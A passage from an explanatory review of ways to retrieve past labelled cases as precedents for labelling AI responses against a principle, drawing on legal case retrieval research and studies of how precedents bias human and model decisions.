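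Tang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *REAKASE-8B*, kept embeddings but changed the text that goes into them. For each Canadian case, GPT-5 summarised the facts in 50 words. They used the sentences where the judge cited an earlier case, which are marked in the dataset, as the issues. They extracted simple relations, such as "claimant – filed – an appeal", with standard software. They then gave GPT-5 all of this and the court's final judgment, and it wrote a 100-word explanation of how the facts and issues led to the result. An embedding model fine-tuned on cases with known precedents turned the facts, issues, relations and explanation into one vector.

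Tang and colleagues tested the system on the 2022 and 2023 COLIEE datasets, where the correct answers are the cases that the court cited. The table gives precision (the share of the first five results that are correct) and mean reciprocal rank (MRR). MRR is the average score over all queries, where a query scores 1/*r* if its first correct case is at rank *r*, or 0 if none of the first five is correct.

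| System | Precision, 2022 (%) | MRR, 2022 (%) | Precision, 2023 (%) | MRR, 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 17.9 | 23.6 | 16.5 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the base model | 21.6 | 26.7 | 18.4 | 25.8 |
| ReaKase-8B without relations or reasoning | 24.6 | 50.7 | 20.7 | 44.9 |
| ReaKase-8B in full | 24.7 | 52.7 | 22.1 | 48.1 |

Tang and colleagues' full system did best, but it kept most of its lead over the base model when they removed the relations and reasoning. Together, the relations and reasoning added 2.0 points of MRR in 2022 and 3.2 in 2023. The rest of the lead came from some mixture of the extra training and the shorter, restructured text, which the comparison doesn't separate. Adding relations alone lowered the 2022 score from 50.7 to 48.8.

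In one example, a man faced exclusion from Canada as a member of a particular organisation, and said he had paid it under duress. The court had to consider whether the coercion amounted to an imminent physical threat. Without the generated reasoning, the system wrongly retrieved a case under the same section of the immigration statute that was decided on unfair procedure and weak evidence. With the reasoning, it retrieved a case about a former member of Iranian intelligence who also claimed duress. The first man lost and the second won a reconsideration, so a good precedent can raise the same question as the new case but have a different answer because the facts differ.

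This is a single example that Tang and colleagues chose, and a labelling team couldn't copy the method directly, because GPT-5 wrote the reasoning for each query from the court's judgment and N has no judgment. They left the judgment itself out of the embedded text because it didn't improve retrieval, but its content still enters through the reasoning, and the samples include phrases such as "judicial review is dismissed". A team could ask a model for the strongest argument for each possible label and embed both, but that would be a different method and would need its own test.

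*GLIER* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2026) infers legal categories from the query in Chinese criminal cases. A fairly small language model generates a charge from the facts, then the legal elements that support it. For a fight in a restaurant, these might be "affray", then "armed brawl" and "multiple participants". The system discards any term that isn't on a fixed list. It then scores each stored case on five signals: the model's confidence in the charge, its confidence in the elements, whether the charge matches, what share of the query's elements the stored case has, and how many words the two texts share.

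The share of matching elements ignores any extra elements in the stored case. This is equivalent to setting β to zero in the contrast model, so F, G and B would all look equally close to N.

On LeCaRDv2, Li, Lv and colleagues measured mean average precision, or MAP, which rewards a system for placing relevant cases near the top:

| Signals used | MAP (%) |
|---|---|
| Legal elements only | 40.88 |
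| Charges only | 48.26 |
| Charges and elements | 50.23 |
| Shared words only (BM25) | 58.43 |
| All signals | 76.58 |

The legal categories alone did worse than plain word matching. The researchers attribute this to ties. If the query is a theft case, every stored theft case matches on the charge, and the categories don't show which one has the most similar facts. But adding the categories to word matching raised the score by 18 points, mostly by ruling out cases that used similar words for a different crime. The full system only narrowly beat the 76.22 scored by KELLER, an earlier method that also breaks cases down by crime.

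Like issue tags, facets would leave a labelling team with many cases tied for similarity. Four yes-or-no facets allow sixteen combinations, so a repository of 10,000 cases would average 625 cases per combination.

**Question-guided retrieval.** In *Augmented Question-guided Retrieval (AQgR) of Indian Case Law*, Vishnuprabha, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini Pro to summarize each past judgment under fields such as facts, issues and reasoning. Given a new set of facts, the model generated the three most relevant legal questions. The system then searched the summaries using both the facts and the questions, and the model explained why each result applied.

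On average, 36 per cent of the retrieved judgments were correct, and the system found 67 per cent of the correct ones. These figures come from 14 queries and only 50 judgments, about 35 of which were relevant to at least one query. Vishnuprabha and colleagues compare the 36 per cent with a previous best of about 16 per cent, but that result came from a much harder benchmark, with some 2,800 judgments to search. They also ran an older system on the same 50 judgments. They report its average precision as 15 per cent, although its individual results average 11 per cent. The version of the new system in that comparison averaged 31 per cent. The new system was better overall but found nothing for three queries where the older one found at least half of the correct judgments. The test supports the idea of searching by legal question, but it's too small to show how large the benefit would be.

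### The record already interprets the principle

Matching cases this way is circular. For N, the facets "the plan opposes professional advice" and "the response leaves the professional out" together make up the violation, so a labeller who can fill them in confidently can label N without a precedent. If the labeller is unsure, they will have to guess, and the software will then find cases that match the guess.

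Suppose N's user mentions having a prescription but not what the prescriber thinks of stopping, and the model extracting the record lists the prescriber as overseeing the plan. This changes two answers, because the plan no longer counts as opposing advice and someone qualified now counts as involved. N's record keeps only "principle engaged" and "leaves the professional out". B and C share both facets with N but have two that N lacks, so they score 0. D shares one of N's facets and lacks the other, so it also scores 0. D, the misleading analogy, therefore ties with the good precedents, and the software's tie-breaking rule determines which ones the labeller sees.

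An embedding search can't make this mistake, since nobody interprets N before the search. With records, a reviewer can at least spot the mistake by comparing "opposes advice: no" with the user's message.

One safeguard is to extract the plain facts before mentioning the principle. A first pass would record that the user has a prescription, that the message doesn't give the prescriber's view, and that the response provides a schedule. A second pass would interpret those facts under the principle. ReaKase-8B's fact summaries come close to the first pass, since the prompt only asks for 50 words. But an unguided summary can omit the deciding fact. Questions like those Feng and colleagues' experts raised are a reasonable middle course. "Did a professional agree to the plan?" directs attention to the right fact without asking whether the principle applies.

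GLIER's results are some evidence against putting facts first. When the model generated the charge and then the elements, MAP was 76.58 per cent, compared with 74.71 when it predicted them separately. Li, Lv and colleagues suggest that the charge helps the model leave out irrelevant elements. They acknowledge that a wrong charge can lead to wrong elements, but conclude that the benefit outweighs this on average. An average gain of about two points doesn't show that the same order would help with borderline items, where the first interpretation is most likely to be wrong and labellers most need precedents.

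Allowing "unknown" as an answer would help. In the example, the software could score the stored cases under both readings of N. B and C get 4 if the prescriber objects and 0 if the prescriber agrees, while D gets −2 and 0 respectively. B and C never rank below D, so the system can safely retrieve them before anyone knows whether the prescriber objects. If the two readings produced different precedents, the labeller should see both sets and the fact that separates them.

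Another safeguard is to extract each record twice and send disagreements to a person. If each extraction gets a yes-or-no facet wrong 10 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the two will disagree on 18 per cent of cases and agree on the wrong answer in only 1 per cent. But if both always make the same errors, the full 10 per cent will go unnoticed. Two runs of one model may well make the same errors in interpreting the principle. A team can check this by comparing the disagreement rate with the error rate that people find in a sample. If errors are common but disagreements are rare, the second extraction adds little.

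Vishnuprabha and colleagues found that the model generated different legal questions from the same facts on different runs. Keeping the three most relevant questions reduced the variation in the results. For practical use, they recommend letting the lawyer choose the issue from the generated list. In labelling, this would let a person see and dispute the interpretation, but the labeller's first impression would then determine which precedents appear.

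Human checks have mostly been encouraging, with two gaps. For GLIER, two law graduate students reviewed 100 extracted records and found that 97 per cent of the charges and 82 per cent of the elements were right, with a kappa of 0.71. But the extraction prompt for stored cases already contained the charge from the conviction, so the 97 per cent is almost no evidence of whether a model can identify the right charge from facts alone. The 82 per cent measures whether the listed elements were correct, not whether any were missing. Vishnuprabha and colleagues had legal experts check for both errors and omissions. Precision was close to 90 per cent for most fields, but recall was notably low for facts, statutes and precedents. For a labelling team, missing facts may be the more serious problem. A reviewer who sees only the record can't notice that it omits the prescriber's agreement, so reviewers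 need to read the original item too.

The most promising way to avoid the circularity is to leave the disputed facet out of the search. Suppose a new response ends with a stock line about seeing a doctor, and the labeller isn't sure whether that counts as pointing the user back. The software can search on the other three facets and show how past labellers treated similar lines. It would return F, with a note that the closing line wasn't enough. The precedent would then help the labeller interpret the principle, which was the reason for retrieving it. None of the systems above works quite this way, and the method depends on someone recognising that the facet is in dispute, so an item that everyone confidently misreads would still get the wrong precedents.

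### Is C a good guide to N?

C, in which a user wants to remove a wall despite an engineer's warning, shares all four facets with N and ties with B for first place. Embeddings and tags both ranked C last. The main attraction of facets is that they can find such cases, but sharing abstract facets doesn't guarantee that the decision in one case applies to the other.

Two cases can share a broad legal question without sharing a narrower one, as an example from Vishnuprabha and colleagues unintentionally shows. To show that different facts can raise the same legal issue, they pair two Indian cases with the question of whether a court may refuse to suspend a sentence because the accused's advocate wouldn't argue the appeal. In the first case, the advocate asked for a postponement and the court cancelled bail. In the second, a member of parliament lost his seat because the court wouldn't suspend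 his conviction, and the case summary doesn't mention an advocate. Both cases concern relief during an appeal, but a precedent on the advocate's conduct would be of little use in the second.

C has a milder version of this problem. Its engineer explicitly warned against what the user planned to do, while N's prescriber only prescribed a drug. One of the open questions about the principle is whether a prescription counts as standing advice against stopping. B, unlike C, can help with that question, because it also involves a prescription and its labellers treated it as standing advice. The harm also differs, since removing a wall may endanger the neighbours, while N's user is deciding about their own treatment. Some labellers might reasonably allow more freedom in N's case.

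CATO was designed to let students argue about differences like these, using a hierarchy that linked its factors to more abstract concerns. If one defendant had signed a confidentiality agreement and another had only been told the information was secret, an advocate could play down the difference by saying that both knew it was confidential. The opponent could insist that a signed promise is stronger. The hierarchy supported both arguments, and students still had to judge which was more persuasive.

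A labelling record can keep both levels. The team could add a facet beneath "opposes professional advice" for the form of the advice, either a prescription or an explicit warning. B then shares five facets with N and scores 5. C still shares four, but C and N each have one that the other lacks, so C scores 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. D, which also involves a prescription, now shares two facets with N and lacks three, so it scores 2 − 3 = −1. C remains the second-best match, and the labeller can see why it is weaker than B.

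Adding too many facets can make the matches worse. With facets for the drug, the dose, the user's age and the length of treatment, cases about antidepressants would move up the list whether or not they raised the same question, and D would move closer to C in the ranking. A workable test for a new facet is whether someone can describe two cases that differ only in that facet and deserve different labels. The brand of antidepressant almost certainly fails this test. The form of the advice may pass, since a labeller could excuse a user who ignores an old prescription but not one who ignores a direct warning.

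## Comparing and combining the three methods

In N, a response helps a user come off an antidepressant without mentioning the prescriber. The three methods rank the same four past cases differently for it:

| Case | Past label | Text embeddings | Issue tags | Facets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: the same as N, but with a heart drug | Violation | 0.78 (3rd) | 1 (joint 1st) | 4 (joint 1st) |
| C: removing a wall against an engineer's warning | Violation | 0.41 (4th) | 0 (4th) | 4 (joint 1st) |
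| D: the prescriber agreed and the response refers back to them | Acceptable | 0.93 (1st) | 1 (joint 1st) | −2 (3rd) |
| A: side effects of the antidepressant | Acceptable | 0.86 (2nd) | 1/3 (3rd) | −4 (4th) |

At *k* = 2, embeddings give the labeller two acceptable cases, tags give one acceptable case and one violation, and facets give two violations. Facets do best here because N is a violation, but a different item can reverse the order.

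### An item on which facets lose

Suppose the user in a new item, H, writes, "How do I come off my heart tablets before my holiday? Don't tell my cardiologist!" The response gives a schedule and doesn't mention the cardiologist. The user's remark implies that the cardiologist would object, so the correct label is "violation". But the model that extracts the facets treats the remark as a joke and records no professional.

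That one mistake changes three of the four answers. H's record now has "no" for every facet except the last, which is whether serious harm is possible with nobody qualified overseeing the plan. Under the same scoring formula, the top precedent is A, an acceptable answer about side effects, with −1. B, C and D tie at −2.

Embeddings would probably rank B first because both texts are about coming off a heart drug. This could happen even if the embedding model represented the remark about the cardiologist no better than the extractor did.

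### What each method finds, misses and costs

| | Text embeddings | Issue tags | Facets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds | Cases with related content | Cases on the same listed question, however worded | Cases with the same deciding features, even on another subject |
| Misses | Cases like C, and small changes that reverse the label | Questions with no tag, and wrongly tagged cases | Facts that the extractor overlooks or misreads |
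| Cost of adding a case | One run of an embedding model | A short reading by a person or model | A longer reading, preferably done twice, with some human checks |
| What a reviewer can check | The two texts and a score | Each tag against its definition | Each answer against the quoted passage |
| New kinds of item | Returns the nearest cases, with no sign that they are unsuitable | Needs a new tag, or "other" | May match on general facets but lack the one that decides the case |

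The first two methods have low computing costs. *ABAI at COLIEE 2026 Task 1* reports that embedding 9,556 long judgments took about 6.7 hours on one machine, or 2.5 seconds each. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec's model tagged appeals court opinions for less than a cent each. Facet records require more model output, but the larger expense is probably paying people to read the original items and look for facts missing from the records.

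The methods also need different updates when a principle changes. Embeddings of the text stay the same, so the team only has to correct the past labels. The team may have to re-extract facets that interpret the principle, such as "opposes professional advice".

### Changing the definition while keeping the task

A direct test would keep the items, past labels and labeller the same and change only the definition of similarity. Such tests are hard to find, and none seems to have compared all three methods on feedback labels. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) came close with a moderation system for the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu. The system retrieves the 16 nearest past posts and takes a vote among the labels of those that are similar enough.

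In one experiment, the team used the same embedding model but changed its input text. The test set had 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe posts from discussions that set men and women against each other. Averaged over the safe and unsafe posts, the system was right 66.7 per cent of the time with the original text, 73.5 per cent with a summary and 86.6 per cent with a structured record. The record contained quotations that might matter to a moderator, along with the post's main claim, topic, subtopic and type of expression.

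This is good evidence that the definition of similarity can matter a lot. Structure alone may not have produced the gain, though, because NoteCap, the model that wrote the records, had trained on 100,000 annotated posts. The system also turned each record into a single embedding, so the experiment didn't test facet-by-facet scoring. The researchers, most of whom work for the platform, were also testing their own system.

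Lu and colleagues also tested whether repeated extraction retrieved the same precedents. Three general-purpose language models each wrote records for the same posts five times. The five nearest cases changed at least once for 7.6 to 22.6 per cent of posts, depending on the model and on whether the posts were safe. They never changed with NoteCap. A labelling team that uses a general-purpose model could therefore store the model's first record for each item, so that anyone reviewing the label sees the same precedents.

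After a policy change that gave a fifth of the posts new labels, the team updated the stored cases without retraining any models. Average precision across four risk levels fell only from 84.6 to 82.9 per cent. This result supports keeping the description of a case separate from the interpretation of the principle, so that a revised principle doesn't require a new search system.

### What the COLIEE scores isolate

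Legal retrieval offers more comparisons, but they measure whether a system finds the cases that a court cited, not whether anyone reaches a better decision. COLIEE scores entries by F1, which combines precision *P* (here, the share of returned cases that the court cited) with recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The best score was 0.335 in 2025 and 0.422 in 2026. Even the 2026 winner was wrong about more than half of the cases it returned. The winning systems combine several kinds of similarity, and the test cases change each year, so comparisons within one team's work are more informative than these scores.

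Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report in *NOWJ@COLIEE 2025* that they came fourth in case retrieval, with a score of 0.198. They tested the same embedding model on full judgments and on summaries, using the 2024 data. Summaries raised the share of cited cases found in the first 200 results from 73.9 to 77.8 per cent, and in the first five from 19.4 to 21.0 per cent. As in Lu and colleagues' experiment and Tang and colleagues' work on ReaKase-8B, retrieval improved when the embedded text was shorter and more organised. But the summaries included the court's conclusion, and an unlabelled item has no equivalent.

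The same university team won in 2026 with a system that removed French text and any case decided after the query, chose candidates with two embedding models, re-ranked them, and then predicted how many to return. *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* describes two re-rankers that started from the same candidates. Fine-tuned language models that read both cases scored 0.388. A small neural network that combined measurements such as embedding similarity, shared words and legal area scored 0.422. Adding the two sets of scores together gave 0.420, no better than the neural network alone.

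This comparison isolates the effect of the re-ranking method, but doesn't show which kind of similarity produces it. The team credits features such as overlap in cited articles and charges, but doesn't list them among the features it used.

ABAI, a lower-placed team, removed one group of features at a time from its system:

| Removed | F1 in the team's own tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.311 |
| A model that reads both cases together | 0.236 |
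| Additional measures of shared words | 0.289 |
| A graph model and one group of embedding scores | 0.299 |
| Shared statutes, judges, legal area and outcome | 0.305 |
| Another embedding score | 0.310 |

Each row shows how much a feature adds when the others are kept. Reading both cases together clearly helped, but the last embedding score added almost nothing, perhaps because other parts of the system already captured the same information. The last two differences are also no larger than the 0.006 to 0.009 variation the team later found when it changed only the random seed.

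ABAI scored only 0.177 in the official contest. The team tested three explanations (changes over time, a badly set cut-off, and unusual test cases), but none accounted for the drop. A labelling team should expect its own tests to overstate performance too, and set some items aside until the design is final.

### Rerunning a graph-based method

CaseLink combines several kinds of similarity in a graph. It connects cases that share many words, and each case to the legal charges it mentions. Each case starts with an embedding, which a neural network then adjusts using the case's neighbours. *UQLegalAI@COLIEE2025* (Huang, 2025) describes a version that came second in 2025 with an F1 of 0.296.

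*A Reproducibility Study of Graph-Based Legal Case Retrieval* (Donabauer and Kruschwitz, 2025) reruns the original method and compares it with the word-matching formula BM25 and with CaseGNN, which represents each case without the network. The table gives nDCG, a measure of ranking quality on which 100 is perfect, for the first five results.

| COLIEE data | BM25 | CaseGNN | CaseLink |
|---|---|---|---|
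| 2022 | 43.1 | 69.3 | 64.9 |
| 2023 | 44.0 | 32.5 | 38.6 |
| 2024 | 45.7 | 38.2 | 47.1 |

In the rerun, CaseLink was significantly better than BM25 only on the 2022 data. Comparing CaseLink with CaseGNN isolates the effect of the network, which helped significantly only on the 2024 data. The original paper reported CaseLink ahead of BM25 by about 37 points in 2022 and 26 in 2023. In the rerun it led by 22 points in 2022 and trailed by 5 in 2023, partly because BM25 scored higher than in the original paper.

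Donabauer and Kruschwitz couldn't repeat one step exactly because OpenAI had withdrawn the version of GPT-3.5 that wrote the case summaries. A team that may need to explain an old label should keep the records its models produced, since it may not be able to produce them again. It should also try plain word matching before a more elaborate method.

### A combined search, step by step

A combined system can begin with a wide search, using both words and embeddings, that keeps perhaps 200 cases. The two methods produce scores on different scales, so the team can merge the rankings with a formula that uses only each case's position, as ABAI did with two word-based rankings:

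score(*c*) = 1/(60 + *r*₁) + 1/(60 + *r*₂),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the ranks of case *c* in the two lists. A case ranked tenth in both scores 0.0286. One ranked first by embeddings and fortieth by words scores 0.0264, so the formula favours cases that both methods rank fairly high.

In a repository of 10,000 cases, C could easily fall outside the first 200 results for N, because it shares few words with N and has a different subject. Similarly, half of the citations ABAI missed never entered its list of candidates, so no re-ranker could have recovered them. If the team has facet records, it can search the whole repository with them and add the best matches as a third list.

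The next step removes decisions that the team has overruled or made under an old version of the principle. It can also remove cases that share no issue tag with the new item, though this would remove C again. If the first search keeps 85 per cent of the good precedents and the tag filter keeps 80 per cent of those, only 68 per cent remain, and later steps cannot recover the rest. It is safer to keep any case that shares a tag or matches closely on facets.

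Software can re-rank the remaining cases by facet, or a language model can read each one alongside the new item and list any differences that would change the label. The second option gives the system another chance to detect the cardiologist in H. If fifty cases are left, at roughly 1,200 tokens (words or word fragments) per pair, the model reads about 60,000 tokens for each new item. It shouldn't see the past labels at this stage.

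The system uses the labels only for the final choice. It takes the highest-ranked cases and makes sure they include the nearest one with the opposite outcome. For N at *k* = 3, the labeller would see B, C and D, with a note that D's prescriber agreed and its response referred the user back. An opposing case should still meet a minimum score, so that the labeller doesn't see an irrelevant case just for balance.

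The system should also drop near-duplicates. Lu and colleagues warn that many almost identical cases can repeat the same labelling error and outweigh better precedents in a vote. They also recommend keeping roughly the same number of cases for each label, because otherwise a common label can win just because it has more stored cases.

COLIEE results support the early steps, at least for finding cited cases. They provide no evidence for including a case with the opposite outcome, because the contest's scoring does not measure contrast.

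### Giving the model every case

A model labeller could skip retrieval and read the whole repository. *Thomson* sets up the COLIEE task similarly, asking a language model to pick one or two likely citations from a corpus supplied with the query. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored perfectly on the 46-profile version of LIMIT, which shows that reading everything can work when the corpus is small.

A repository of 10,000 cases at 600 tokens each comes to 6 million tokens for every new item. Reusing the processed text between items would reduce the cost, but not the amount of text the model has to consider. The 200 cases decided under one principle would come to 120,000 tokens, which is more practical.

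This removes the risk that a search misses the right precedent, but similarity still matters. The model decides which cases to rely on, and there is no score or tag to show why. Lu and colleagues cite research showing that a model's judgment can depend on where the relevant information appears in a long prompt. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) cites evidence that labelled examples can bias a model towards the most common label or the most recent examples. A repository in which 80 per cent of cases are labelled acceptable could therefore push the label for N towards "acceptable", even if none of those cases resembles N.

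Human labellers can't read that much, so they would still need retrieval. But for a principle with few past cases, a team could have a model read them all, then compare the precedents it names with those the search returned.

### Scoring a definition of similarity

The usual way to score a definition is to ask experts which past cases are relevant to a set of test items. Recall at *k* is the share of those relevant cases that appear in the first *k* results. Like the oracle line in Chen and Zhang's study, it shows what the search makes available to the labeller, not what the labeller does with it. It also ignores the order of those results.

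Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, takes account of both order and degrees of relevance. If experts give the case at rank *i* a grade *g*_i, then

DCG = *g*₁/log₂ 2 + *g*₂/log₂ 3 + … + *g*_k/log₂(*k* + 1),

and nDCG is this total divided by the highest total that any ordering could achieve. A relevant case counts for less the further down the list it appears.

Neither measure tests whether a search responds to a deciding feature. To test this, the team can write a twin of each test item that changes one deciding feature and keeps all other wording the same. People who understand the principle should first confirm that the correct label changes. N's twin, N′, is the same except that the prescriber has agreed to the plan, which makes it acceptable. A search passes if the first result for each item has that item's correct label.

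Suppose experts grade overall relevance from 0 to 3, and give B and D a 3 and A and C a 1 for both items. Two invented search methods, P and Q, return these results:

| | First two results for N | First two results for N′ | Recall at 2 | nDCG at 2 | Passes the pair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | D, B | D, B | 100% | 1.00 | No |
| Q | B, C | D, C | 50% | 0.74 | Yes |

Recall here counts cases graded 2 or higher. P scores highest on both standard measures, but it ranks D first whether or not the prescriber agreed. B and D are both useful to read, so the experts' grades aren't wrong, but they don't reflect which one should guide the label.

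The team should count the pairs in which a method gets both items right rather than average over single items, because a method that ignores the changed fact will always get one twin right and score 50 per cent. An average can also rise while a method gets worse at identifying violations, as happened in Mazzoni and Failla's results on PluRule, one of their datasets. PluRule pairs a Reddit comment that breaks a community's rule with one from the same discussion that is treated as complying. With all the rules and five precedents, a model called Jev correctly handled 43.9 per cent of the violating comments and 63.2 per cent of the compliant ones, an average of 53.6. With only precedents, and fewer rules to choose from, it correctly handled 26.5 and 90.0 per cent, an average of 58.3.

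The second result looks better mostly because Jev was more likely to answer that no rule was broken. The averages don't show which result was better, because Jev could have got both comments right in 7.1 to 43.9 per cent of pairs in the first test and 16.5 to 26.5 per cent in the second. Paired comments also usually differ in many ways, so a failure doesn't show which fact the model missed, as it would with twins written for the purpose.

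The facet score from the running example also fails the test on N and N′. For N′, the answers to "opposes advice" and "harm with nobody qualified overseeing" become "no", and B, C and D all score 0. Tripling the weight of "opposes advice" fixes this, because D then ranks first for N′ while B and C still rank first for N.

A second twin shows the limits of adjusting weights. In N″, the prescriber hasn't agreed, but the response refers the user back to them, so the correct label is again "acceptable". D ranks above B for N″ only if "leaves the professional out" weighs more than twice as much as the other two facets combined. For N′, those two facets together must weigh more than twice as much as "leaves the professional out", so no set of weights can meet both conditions. The set of past decisions lacks a case like N″, in which the user acted against advice and the response sent them back to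 the professional.

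## How a badly chosen precedent changes a label

Suppose an embedding search for N returns only D, which looks almost identical to N and is labelled "acceptable". The labeller concludes that responses of this kind are allowed and labels N "acceptable" too, although it is a violation. The labeller used the right principle and read D's label correctly, but didn't check N for the prescriber's agreement and the referral back that made D acceptable.

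### Four retrieval errors

A misleading analogy is one of four retrieval errors that can lead to the same wrong label, and each needs a different correction.

| Error | What the labeller sees for N | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing good precedent | A, but not B or C | A wider search, or a decision from the principle alone |
| Misleading analogy | D, correctly labelled "acceptable" | A comparison of deciding features |
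| Wrong stored label | B, recorded as "acceptable" by mistake | A fresh decision on B |
| One-sided set | Five acceptable cases, all correctly labelled, although the repository also holds close violations | A search for close cases with the opposite label |

A careful labeller can recognise that D is a bad precedent by comparing its facts with N's. If B's stored label is wrong, the same comparison makes things worse, because B's facts match N's and give the labeller good reason to trust it. A one-sided set of precedents is also hard to notice, because each case is sound when the labeller checks it individually and the problem is what the search left out.

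### Six past cases and a prison sentence

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of one-sided sets of past cases in *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process*. They recruited 94 law students specialising in criminal law, 82 of whom had passed China's national judicial exam. Each participant sentenced the same four defendants, one each for injury, robbery, rape and murder. The platform named the crime and the relevant law and showed six past cases from LeCaRDv2.

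For each crime, the researchers ranked 30 candidate cases by severity of sentence and divided them into the lightest, middle and harshest ten. A light list contained three light and three middle cases, a harsh list three middle and three harsh, and a control list two of each. Participants got a randomly chosen list for each crime, so the same person could see a harsh list for robbery and a light one for murder. The researchers excluded five people who finished in under 30 minutes, which left 89.

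| | Injury | Robbery | Rape | Murder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court's actual sentence (months) | 7 | 42 | 39 | 156 |
| Average with light list | 6.7 | 32.9 | 30.5 | 136.5 |
| Average with control list | 5.7 | 37.1 | 34.0 | 135.1 |
| Average with harsh list | 7.3 | 49.6 | 38.7 | 161.5 |
| *p*, harsh against control | 0.129 | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.008 |
| *p*, light against control | 0.065 | 0.483 | 0.205 | 0.200 |
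| *p*, harsh against light | 0.557 | below 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.044 |

Compared with the control list, the harsh list added 12.5 months for robbery (34 per cent), 4.7 for rape (14 per cent) and 26.4 for murder (20 per cent). Light lists made no significant difference, although the averages for robbery and rape fell by about four months. With roughly 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed an effect of that size. Only one of its twelve comparisons, between harsh and light lists for robbery, would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The results for robbery, rape and murder are all in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring.

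For rape and murder, the harsh lists brought the average sentence closer to the one the court had imposed, so they did not necessarily make the sentences worse. Cases with harsher sentences probably also had more serious facts, so the experiment can't show whether participants responded to the facts or the sentences.

In the injury case, ten participants chose supervision or detention, the lightest punishments for this crime. Six were among the 32 people with the harsh list, four were among the 30 with the control list, and none were among the 27 with the light list. In interviews, all ten said the retrieved cases had influenced them. Some saw similar circumstances in a past case and thought the mitigating facts justified a punishment short of prison. Others thought their defendant had done something much less serious than the defendants in the past cases, who had received less than a year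 in prison, so they chose a lighter punishment.

A list of harsh sentences can move some people's sentences closer to those on the list and other people's further away, and an average can hide both effects. The numbers are small, and the researchers noticed the pattern only afterwards, but it suggests that a labeller may use a precedent as a contrast as well as a model.

In the questionnaire, most participants said they were confident in the sentences they gave and found the retrieved cases helpful. Most correctly disagreed that the lists were biased by the defendant's gender, age or region. Wang and colleagues take the confidence as a sign that nobody noticed the manipulation. This is weak evidence, because the questions about bias did not cover whether the list as a whole was harsh.

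In feedback labelling, the closest equivalent to a criminal sentence is a severity rating, since both can shift by small amounts. If labellers can choose only "acceptable" or "violation", the same influence would change the label only for items near the boundary. The participants had little practical experience of sentencing, so trained labellers may be harder to influence.

### Labels and facts can pull a model in opposite directions

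Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, separated the two influences that the sentencing study mixed. They gave language models a written policy, a request such as a refund claim, and three past cases. The main test used 65 close-call requests under nine real policies. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved each request on some tries and denied it on others. For each request, one of the researchers wrote three near-copies that deserved approval and three that deserved denial. The team then showed either set with all three cases marked "approve", all three marked "deny", or no decisions.

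| Recorded decisions | Approval rate with facts that deserve approval (%) | Approval rate with facts that deserve denial (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All "approve" | 44.1 | 73.6 |
| None shown | 33.1 | 59.2 |
| All "deny" | 5.6 | 28.7 |

Without precedents, DeepSeek approved 55.1 per cent of the time. Switching the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by an average of 41.7 percentage points for DeepSeek and 32.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, so a wrong stored label can seriously distort later decisions.

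The facts had the opposite effect. When the cases were shown without their decisions, those that deserved approval led to 26.2 points less approval than those that deserved denial, possibly because a borderline request looks weak beside cases that clearly meet the rules. Some of the law students said something similar about the injury case. Even with three correctly marked approvals, the approval rate was 44.1 per cent, lower than with no precedents. A team therefore can't predict which way a one-sided set of precedents will push a label just by counting the labels in it.

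Three people judged 40 of the requests to test whether the facts mainly affected those that deserved denial, which might have made the effect a useful correction. The effect was about the same size on requests they would approve (24.6 points) as on those they would deny (23.3 points), so it moved some decisions away from their judgments.

Yao and colleagues also showed DeepSeek near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Switching the recorded decisions moved approval by 9.0 points, compared with 42.7 for near-copies of the request itself. The facts had an effect of 22.3 points with the different request and 29.0 with the same one. A wrong label therefore does the most harm on the closest match, which is what a similarity search tries to return.

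The task resembles feedback labelling because a model applies written rules to a specific item, but the large effects come from borderline items. When the researchers applied precedents from other requests to items outside their selection, switching the decisions changed approval by about four points.

### When a related passage misleads more than an unrelated one

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly a wrong passage tempts a model that is answering a question. They gave the model a question *q* and a passage *p* that did not contain the answer, and told it to decline if the passage was no help. The distracting effect is

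DE(*q*, *p*) = 1 − P(model declines | *q*, *p*).

A score of 0.9 means the model would answer 90 per cent of the time when it should decline. The researchers then put wrong passages next to one containing the right answer. A weakly distracting passage (score below 0.2) lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 81.1 to 80.1 per cent, and a strongly distracting one (score above 0.8) lowered it to 75.2 per cent. Across seven models, strongly distracting passages lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points. An earlier study that Amiraz and colleagues cite found that random passages did not have this effect.

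Of the four kinds of passage that the researchers generated, those on a related topic that gave no answer distracted models least. Those that gave a wrong answer with a disclaimer, such as "may have been", distracted models most on average. This is a concern for labelling because every precedent comes with an answer, its label.

Better retrieval did not solve the problem. It may return fewer wrong passages, but those that remain are more convincing. The wrong passages ranked near the top were the most distracting, and adding a re-ranker made the top ones even more distracting. The models had between 3 and 70 billion parameters and were answering factual questions, so the size of the effect may differ when current models apply a principle.

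*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean legal benchmark, tests whether models can recognise a bad precedent by themselves. It gives 13 models the facts of a case and asks whether a proposed list of relevant precedents is right. This was the hardest of its four tasks, with an average F1 of 0.534, compared with 0.699 for checking summaries of judgments. The best model, GPT-5.4, answered every version of an item correctly for 78.2 per cent of items.

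Models were particularly bad at detecting that a relevant precedent was missing. They averaged 33.2 per cent accuracy on those items, although always giving the more common answer would have scored 76.0 per cent. This suggests they mostly accepted incomplete lists. The result comes from only ten source items, and the models had to answer yes or no with almost no room to reason. The wrong candidates were unrelated cases, which should be easier to reject than D, so *TriBench-Ko* provides little evidence about how models handle misleading analogies.

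### Suggested labels and human annotators

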